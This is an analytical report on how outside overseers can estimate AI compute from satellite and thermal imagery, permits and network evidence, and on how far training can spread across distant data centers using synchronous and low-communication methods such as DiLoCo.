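The Federation of American Scientists used images to test public statements about a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

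An overseer who relied on press releases would have expected 100 megawatts in Ajman more than a year too early. Overestimating capacity is the safer error, but a company that wanted to hide its capacity could understate it, and the same pictures would show that too.

Visible-light images are much less useful once construction stops, because a finished building looks the same whether it is full of working chips or half empty, apart from a few clues such as parked cars. Thermal images could help because working chips give off heat. HotSat-2, a satellite launched by the British company SatVu in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The federation expects that to be fine enough to pick out parts of a data center, though its study didn't test this. Epoch AI already uses drones with thermal cameras at some sites. Heat can show that a building is running and perhaps roughly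 how hard, but training and inference both produce it, so telling them apart would take an inspection or access to the operator's records.

### Sites that make their own power

A developer that builds its own power supply can keep much of its demand out of the grid operator's records. This missing demand is easiest to overlook when the site also draws power from the grid. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 megawatts to SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and had a request for 150 more. Those figures excluded power from the gas turbines that the company, then called xAI, had installed there.

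Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs that opponents commissioned from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines. Satellite imagery could also have been used for the first count if someone had ordered it.

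The generators for xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis are in another state. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought a former power plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit. Seven turbines there could produce about 245 megawatts. Medium-voltage lines carry the power to Memphis, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. A search of Tennessee's air permits would not have found these turbines, and neither would a search of Mississippi's during the first year.

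Colossus 2 is now among the better measured sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) compares three estimates from June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing implied at least 830 megawatts for the servers alone, or 946 with the usual allowance for other IT equipment. Chips produce the same heat whatever the source of their electricity, so estimating capacity from cooling equipment works equally well off the grid. Turbines provide a second measurement that a grid-connected site lacks.

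Generating power on site has become common. Abilene runs on a mix of its own gas turbines and the grid, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports 6.8 gigawatts of private generation under construction for OpenAI's Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects almost all such sites to connect to the grid eventually, at which point they need a substation and the grid operator learns about them.

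Solar panels have no exhaust stacks and need no air permit, though diesel backup generators do. The panels cover so much land that even free images would show them. But the southern California design by Newkirk and colleagues has almost seven times as much panel capacity as load, so an analyst who assumed the two were equal would greatly overestimate the size of the data center.

### Measuring a Chinese site

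Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test than Abilene because Huawei discloses much less. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

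Water vapor above a building's cooling towers and colored ghost images around its fans are signs that it is running. The ghost images appear because satellite cameras can record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade is in a different place in each color. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, a local government notice from September implied construction was complete.

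The equipment racks in the surrounding district are reportedly about 76 percent full, so Epoch AI reduces the 286 megawatts for all four buildings to 216, and counts 170 for the three in use. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened that these three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

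That range is wide, but even its upper end is a tenth of Colossus 2's current compute. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Cottier and Bye looked broadly across China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, a VNET site in Ulanqab and a Huawei site in Wuhu. Their search can't rule out a large site that nobody has written about.

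Official statistics provide a rough check. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the equivalent number of H100s depends on the number format. The region has about 183,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or about 367,000 if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Either way, one of China's main computing regions has less than half the compute of the single site in Abilene.

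### What the database leaves out

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The database's first 13 sites had accounted for about 15 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent for 86 sites in September 2026.

The database omits some compute by design. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the minimum size for inclusion as roughly 100 megawatts of IT power once the site is complete, with a lower minimum outside the United States. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Coverage of China is also thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the database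 when it had 86 sites, shows only three in China.

The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how analysts had to supplement images of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio with land-use maps and turbine permits, because the site combines weatherproof tents, leased space and ordinary data center buildings.

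Images also can't show whose work the chips are doing, and rental agreements are often secret. In Abilene, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same developer, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Someone looking at a satellite picture of the area could easily mistake the two sites for one large campus with one customer.

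### The largest sites today

Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power between them. The five largest are now all in the United States.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
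| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The ranking changes quickly. In early November New Carlisle was still first, but by 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should lead with 2,263 megawatts. New Carlisle is due to grow to 1,925 megawatts by then, and two new sites, a Stargate campus in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should each have more than 1,600. One of the largest planned sites is in the United Arab Emirates, where the technology company G42 is building a Stargate site for OpenAI. Epoch AI projects that it will have 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, more than any site has today.

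Texas has 15 of the sites in the database, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Because Epoch AI began with American sites, the database exaggerates the US lead. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026), an analysis by the research firm BloombergNEF, gives a less biased figure. At the end of September 2025, companies were building more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide, about three quarters of it in the United States. This total includes data centers with no AI chips.

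Chinese companies have a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting The New York Times, reports that they had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by then, and that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. On these figures, Chinese companies had about 6 percent of the capacity sold, or 7 percent of the capacity in operation.

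### Few owners, many sites

Ownership is even more concentrated than these national figures suggest. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the five largest American owners had 71 percent at the end of 2025.

Compute is spread more evenly among users. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e on the same date, or 38 percent of the 16 million counted as in operation. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had around half of them. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had 10 to 15 percent. An overseer who watched only these developers could therefore miss half or more of all AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster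 than the rest of the industry.

Individual sites hold much smaller shares than individual owners do. The five largest sites have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, 28 percent of the total in the database. Since the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, these sites hold roughly 13 percent of that compute, or between 8 and 22 percent given the uncertainty in coverage. This estimate is approximate because it mixes power with compute, but the contrast with the 71 percent held by five owners is too large to be an artifact. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts, not far above the usual minimum for inclusion. In BloombergNEF's wider count of 831 data centers under construction, the average is about 28 megawatts.

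The number of sites also depends on whether a tracker groups nearby campuses together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that some trackers treat several Google campuses around Omaha as one site and several around Columbus, Ohio, as another, which makes these the two largest sites in the world. Epoch AI lists the campuses separately, so none of them appears in its top five.

A company could also deliberately stay below the minimum by splitting its chips among sites. At the five largest sites, one H100e takes about 0.9 kilowatts of IT power on average, so a million H100e need about 900 megawatts. A company could put them in one site, which would be the third largest in the world, or in ten sites of 90 megawatts, each just below Epoch AI's usual cutoff for the United States. Each of the eight buildings in Abilene has 103 megawatts, so each would barely have qualified if Crusoe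 had put them in eight different counties.

A cutoff in megawatts becomes less effective every year because better chips provide more compute for the same power. The record for compute at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. A 90-megawatt site would hold about 73,000 H100e with Colossus 1's mix of chips and 111,000 with Abilene's newer ones.

Ten sites of 90 megawatts would still be visible. Each would have cooling units, generators and a substation, and the federation's study treats data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts as large enough to recognize. An overseer could lower the cutoff and watch many more places. At $3,000 per image, monthly pictures of all 831 construction sites would cost about $30 million a year, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building and equipping Abilene. Analysts' time would cost more than the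 pictures, and the analysts would still need a reason to think that ten medium-sized buildings in ten counties were connected.

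## Deciding whether distant data centers work as one cluster

Ten medium-sized data centers in ten counties could be ten separate businesses or one cluster. The two cases look the same from above because they differ in the network between the sites and in what the owner runs on it. An overseer therefore needs to know how one organization can train a model across several sites and what kind of network that requires.

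### How several sites train one model

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters. The usual way to divide this work among sites is synchronous data parallelism:

1. Every site holds an identical copy of the model.
2. The operator splits the batch among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
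3. Each site computes a gradient from its share of the data.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the averaged gradient to its copy, so that all the copies match again, and the next step begins.

Only gradients have to cross long distances. Inside a site, the operator splits the model among chips, which swap intermediate results many times per step. Nvidia keeps that traffic within each data center and reduces the traffic between sites by exchanging gradients in three stages. First, the chips at each site add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model. Each chip then combines its slice with the matching slice from the other site. Finally, the chips at each site share the finished slices with each other.

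Because the copies of the model have to match, every site waits for the slowest one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that a single chip running 10 percent slow delays the whole run by 10 percent.

### Latency and bandwidth

How long an exchange takes depends on how far the signal has to travel and how much data the link can carry per second (its bandwidth).

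exchange time = fiber length × 5 microseconds per kilometer + gradient size ÷ bandwidth

If the chips are idle during the exchange, the run slows down by the exchange time divided by the time it takes to process a batch. In practice, they can start sending the first parts of the gradient while still computing the rest, so the real slowdown is smaller.

Distance matters little for large runs. Suppose each training step takes 5 seconds and the operator will accept a 5 percent slowdown, or 250 milliseconds per exchange. In that time a signal could travel 50,000 kilometers through fiber, which is more than the Earth's circumference. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the American coasts at about 43 milliseconds, which is less than 1 percent of a 5-second step. They thought such a delay would make standard synchronous training difficult, but it would be a serious problem only for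 runs with much shorter steps.

Bandwidth is the tighter limit. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model is 32 terabits. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need almost an hour to send it. MAREA, a transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits per second, could send it in 0.16 seconds if one company had the whole cable to itself. An overseer can rule out joint training that exchanges full gradients if the link between two sites is too slow, but not just because the sites are far apart or in different countries.

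### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applied this arithmetic to a cluster far larger than any that exists. Despite the title, this is multi-site training in the sense used here, because a single company would run the cluster. The design puts data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the data centers with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. Together the sites would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs. That is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times the 10²⁶ threshold, in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed.

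The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text, roughly word-sized).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Sending the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 milliseconds |
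| Worst-case slowdown | 216 milliseconds ÷ 4.8 seconds | 4.5 percent |

The run would therefore take at most five extra days. Epoch AI chose ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, because it is harder to spread across distant data centers than other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning.

The network would cost about $410 million. Fiber accounts for $290 million of that, at around $53,000 per kilometer to bury it and another $6,700 per kilometer for the fiber itself. Switches at the 23 sites add $120 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers $150 billion, so the network would add only about 0.2% to the total.

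That estimate is probably too low, because it omits the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. At 800 gigabits per second per transceiver, every link would need 7,500 of them at each end, and the whole ring would need 345,000. If they cost $5,000 apiece, they would add $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's figure for the entire network. The network would still cost less than 1 percent as much as the data centers and servers, so Epoch AI's conclusion holds.

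The assumption about batch size is shakier. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but adding data to a batch barely improves the gradient beyond a point called the critical batch size. Epoch AI got its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments in which the critical size grew with the square root of the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the imagined run would have 0.27 seconds per step, and an exchange of 216 milliseconds would make it up to 80 percent slower. More bandwidth would help, but the 24 milliseconds of latency alone would still be 9 percent of each step.

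### Why companies prefer a single site while they can get one

Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can, and to link distant ones only when they can't get enough power any other way. A multi-site run is harder to engineer, and every long link is one more thing that can fail. Failures are frequent even without long links. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta's recent training runs were interrupted once per 47,000 GPU-hours on average, or about every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. A company with many sites also has to deal with many permitting authorities. And a cluster in one place can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication than long links can carry.

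The main reason to split a cluster across distant sites is to get enough power. Utilities hesitate to sign contracts for several gigawatts with one customer, since they would be left with unused power lines if the customer went bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests above 200 megawatts. But all 23 sites in its design for a distributed cluster exceed 200 megawatts, so splitting the cluster wouldn't avoid that wait. Any time saved would have to come from building next to power plants that already have spare capacity.

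Epoch AI expected single sites to reach up to about one gigawatt and clusters above 10 gigawatts to use linked sites. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has already passed one gigawatt, and several companies plan sites of around two. So far, companies are behaving as Epoch AI predicted, and a 10-gigawatt network may be further off than one would expect from the arithmetic alone.

### What companies have trained across sites

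When companies announce linked data centers, they often don't make clear whether someone has trained a model across the sites or whether the network could support such training.

| Project | Distance between buildings | Known joint training | Announced or planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini | not public | Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | |
| Nvidia's test | about 1,000 km | a run with a 340-billion-parameter model | |
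| Microsoft's Fairwater | several states apart | no named model | one network for training across regions |
| Meta's Prometheus | one business park and its surroundings | the Muse models | about 1 million GPUs |
| WhiteFibre's Continuum | 83 km | no named model | on sale since October 2026 |

Google was early to train a single model across several data centers. According to its technical report *Gemini* (2023), it trained Gemini Ultra this way on TPUs, splitting the model across the chips in each group of 4,096 and the data across groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with groups of 8,960 newer chips. But "multiple datacenters" can mean neighboring buildings. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 2.5 took 2 to 20 of these groups and suspects that they were in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

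Google is well placed to train over longer distances. In 2024 Patel and colleagues identified three Google campuses about 15 miles apart around Omaha and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026, based on construction and fiber upgrades already under way. These projects are good evidence that Google could train a model across the campuses, but not that any particular training run does so.

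Nvidia's experiment is the best public test of training across distant data centers. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. With the GPUs split, training ran at more than 96 percent of its single-site speed, and the chips achieved 49 percent of their theoretical peak instead of 51. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 kilometers of straight fiber would give, presumably because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. The result is strong evidence that latency is manageable but weaker evidence about bandwidth, because Abilene alone has about 130 times as many chips as the experiment used, and the largest models have several times as many parameters.

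Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network, saying in November 2025 that dedicated fiber connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance between the sites to the availability of land and power, and says the network contains 120,000 miles of fiber. It describes sites in different states working on one job, but doesn't name a model that Microsoft or a customer trained that way. The Wisconsin site didn't open until June 2026, according to the Russian news site ServerNews (2026). Microsoft trained one of its recent models, MAI-Base-1, on 8,192 GPUs at a single site, according to the technical notes *mai 1*.

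Two sites can also use the network to contribute to the same model without working on the same batch. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) divides modern training into several kinds of work, including pretraining, fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data, and describes using the network to assign each kind to whichever site has room.

Meta has made more progress with joint training, but over shorter distances. Lee and colleagues report that the company trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany. Prometheus now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings that work as a single machine. Meta plans to expand it to a million GPUs. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes even larger clusters across several regions, which are also still planned.

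Meta is building the network for those plans. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between a pair of regions as 16 to 48 petabits per second, roughly three to eight times what Epoch AI's design requires. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) add in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta has built regional backbones for longer distances. Even so, the network within a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as its connection to other buildings can carry, so engineers have to keep most traffic local.

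A much smaller company now sells a linked cluster as a product. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre connects two data centers 83 kilometers apart with a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fiber would need 0.83 milliseconds, so latency could barely improve. The bandwidth is 1/44 of what Epoch AI's design calls for, but that design is for an enormous model. If a batch takes 5 seconds and an exchange may take 250 milliseconds, 136 terabits per second in each direction is enough for a model of about 2 trillion parameters. That is the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025.

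WhiteFibre needs only 12 strands of fiber for this, which it leases from the network company Zayo. A third company, QTS, owns the buildings, and the customers who train models are separate from all three. WhiteFibre operates the combined cluster, so an overseer who wanted to stop a training run would at least know which company to contact.

### Easy to find, easy to miscount

Linked sites like those large companies build are not much harder to detect than separate ones. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would have 307 megawatts of total power, or about 227 megawatts of IT power, which is more than twice the usual minimum for inclusion in Epoch AI's database.

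An overseer who looked at the 23 sites one by one would still badly misjudge them. The largest would have about 577 megawatts of IT power, so none would be among today's five largest data centers, but together they would have more than six times the compute of Colossus 2.

Analysts can also make the mistake of counting too many sites as one cluster. Microsoft says its network will link the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and to the rest of its data centers. Counting everything on that network as one cluster would greatly overestimate the largest run Microsoft could carry out, because many of those machines are serving customers and some of the links may be too slow. The compute at the largest single site is a lower bound on what the company could put into one run, and the total compute at all the sites with fast enough links is an upper bound.

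Synchronous training also sets a minimum size for each site. In Epoch AI's design, every site exchanges 6 petabits per second with each of its two neighbors. A rack of 72 GPUs has network ports for 28.8 terabits per second, so a site needs at least 417 racks, which draw about 82 megawatts, to carry this traffic. Epoch AI mentions that special network equipment could halve this minimum. A company that wanted to hide the same run in a thousand 10-megawatt buildings would have to use a training method that exchanges much less data. The minimum is lower for smaller models because their gradients are smaller and need less bandwidth.

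### Evidence that sites belong together

Prometheus is a good test of what outsiders can work out because it mixes tents, leased space and ordinary halls. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts 27 buildings there as one site, although some belong to the landlords QTS and Vantage. Someone using only ownership records would have split the buildings into separate sites.

In August 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a row of six. The gas plant next to them was running at about 69 percent of its capacity, close to the two-thirds expected if it served only those six tents and four were operating. This suggests that the plant powers the tents, but it doesn't show that they are connected to a network.

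Analysts relied on industry sources for information about the network. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* inferred in 2025 that Meta's owned and leased sites in Ohio shared one network, and named the model of switch. Meta has since confirmed that the buildings work together, but it is still hard to tell where the cluster ends. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, Prometheus also uses capacity that Meta rents from nearby cloud companies. Those chips would belong to other companies, and the buildings that house them might not be on Epoch AI's map.

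New fiber is the most visible sign of a link between distant sites. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) explains that its clusters have outgrown its existing campuses, so it looks for land nearby and then gradually farther away. It usually has to dig to lay enough fiber. A single link between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the worldwide backbone Meta had built over the previous ten years, which clearly distinguishes it from an ordinary office or web connection. Links longer than about 150 kilometers also need stations to amplify the light, which would be large and require planning permits. The average link in Epoch AI's ring is 209 kilometers long, so the design implies a couple of dozen such stations or more. An overseer could look for these stations and for excavation permits along highways.

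A lack of construction proves little, however. WhiteFibre leases fiber that was already in the ground, and Microsoft reused some it had bought years earlier. In such cases the evidence is in contracts. The fiber's owner knows which two buildings a customer has connected and with how many strands, and suppliers know who has ordered large numbers of long-distance transceivers. A government could demand these records, which private analysts rarely see.

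This evidence shows that sites could train together, but not whether they do. Power use might help settle that. Large training jobs make a site's power demand rise and fall as the chips switch between computing and communicating, and demand at sites working on the same batches should rise and fall together. A grid operator, or two operators sharing data, could in principle look for matching patterns. But these swings endanger the grid, so companies are learning to smooth them out. Microsoft gives the chips extra work when their power use drops, limits their power and uses energy storage. A steady load would therefore not show that two sites are working separately.

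The operator's own network records would be better evidence. Synchronous training sends a burst of data of nearly constant size in both directions at every step for weeks, a pattern that copying files or serving users would rarely produce. Meta encrypts the traffic between its regions, but encryption doesn't hide how much data a link carries or when. The owner of leased dark fiber can't supply these records, because the customer installs the equipment at both ends. Only the cluster's operator has them, along with the software logs that list which chips worked on which job. An overseer would need the operator's cooperation or a legal right to see them.

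## Judging how far training can spread over slow links and small sites

Synchronous training needs a lot of fiber and sites above a minimum size, both of which an overseer can look for. Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, greatly reduces both requirements. Google DeepMind has tested it between its own data centers, and several startups use it for decentralized training over the internet.

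### Working alone, then averaging

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, sets out the basic version:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for H steps, using its own share of the data.
3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
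4. The groups average these changes.
5. Every group applies the average to the copy it started from, and the next round begins.

In step 5, the groups also carry over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

The groups communicate once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, but that alone isn't enough for home internet connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of more than 100 papers, training DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if full gradients were exchanged at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Communicating once every 500 steps would reduce that to ten years.

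Developers therefore also compress the changes, either by sending each number with fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, used both methods. Its participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction.

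Letting the groups work alone produces a worse model for the same amount of computation. Their copies drift apart, and averaging them improves the model less than a gradient the groups compute together. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase lost another third, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the computation of an ordinary one. Nobody has tested that many groups, so the sixfold figure is a guess, but splitting a run into smaller pieces clearly takes more chips.

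Basic DiLoCo also makes every group wait for the slowest one. Koneputugodage et al. (2026) call its synchronization "bandwidth-heavy and brittle" and propose letting the copies of the model agree only approximately, so that a late or failed participant does less damage. Google's newer version uses a central synchronizer that waits for a minimum number of groups and leaves out late ones until they return.

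### Google's test between its own data centers

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

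In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was almost unchanged, at 64.1 percent against 64.4 percent with conventional training. But these models were small, and the tests used only a few groups, where the averaging penalty should be smallest.

Google did this work so that a chip failure would stop only one group, idle chips anywhere in the company could contribute, and two generations of TPU could share a run. These reasons have little to do with power shortages. The gain from isolating failures could be large. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single group spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, while 16 separate groups spent 86 percent. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center*, expects such networks to supplement the huge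 clusters used for leading models, since the most tightly coupled work still needs purpose-built sites.

A link of 5 gigabits per second is hard for an overseer to detect. It needs no trench along a highway and no special order of transceivers, so it would not appear in excavation permits or suppliers' records. The overseer could still use the owner's records, and in Google's design a single synchronizer communicates with every group.

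Long distances don't prevent distributed training either. In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported a training run on two clusters about 9,000 miles apart. Light takes roughly 72 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber, a trivial delay when the clusters work independently for minutes at a time. Hardly any country is that wide, so two clusters that far apart will almost always be under different governments.

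### What people have trained over the internet

The table estimates training compute with a common rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 machines |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines over the run |
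| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved contributors only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all |

Pluralis splits the model among the participants, so nobody needs a machine big enough to hold all of it, while the others give each participant a full copy. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest run of its kind, and the company has since turned to training several newer models in parallel.

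*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the run that took the record. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval. Participants trained alone for 20 minutes, uploaded their compressed changes and downloaded everyone else's. A validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which to include. A blockchain handled coordination and rewards.

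The exchange reportedly took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the connection speeds as at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, but that can't be right, because downloading 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The numbers would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. In that case, the run shows what scattered servers with very good connections can do, and is weaker evidence about home computers.

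The run was also tiny. Twenty participants with eight chips each make 160 B200s, the equivalent of about 400 H100s. At the Abilene site's power per chip, they would need a third of a megawatt, too little for satellite analysts to notice even if all the chips had been in one room.

Covenant-72B scores 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly ahead of the 65.6 percent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much training data. It trails on some other tests. Covenant also used newer data and training recipes than LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slow links. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) says Covenant would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

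### Why Epoch AI expects no catch-up this decade

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up around mid-2031.

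Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to stop this growth, because developers have yet to combine many of the known compression methods. It doubts that they can gather enough chips. Companies at the frontier can afford proper data centers and have little reason to train over the internet, which leaves the job to small firms and volunteers. There are two precedents for how much hardware such networks can attract:

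- Folding@home, at its peak speed, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That would have been enough for GPT-4's generation of models.
- Bitcoin miners own equipment and infrastructure worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site, which could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI infers from these that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold a year a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Frontier training would grow almost 100-fold in those 2.8 years, so even a network on the scale of Bitcoin would end up about 20 times behind. The shorter growth period strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion, and the loss of quality from averaging and compression would add to the gap.

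The precedents are loose. Bitcoin pays its miners automatically, and a training network would need to give people a comparable reason to contribute. Covenant tries to do this with rewards, which attracted about 70 participants.

Progress in 2026 looks slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and another 20-fold increase would require a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2027. Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of it with the hypothetical 10-gigawatt run. That is roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B, and the gap to today's largest runs is presumably wider.

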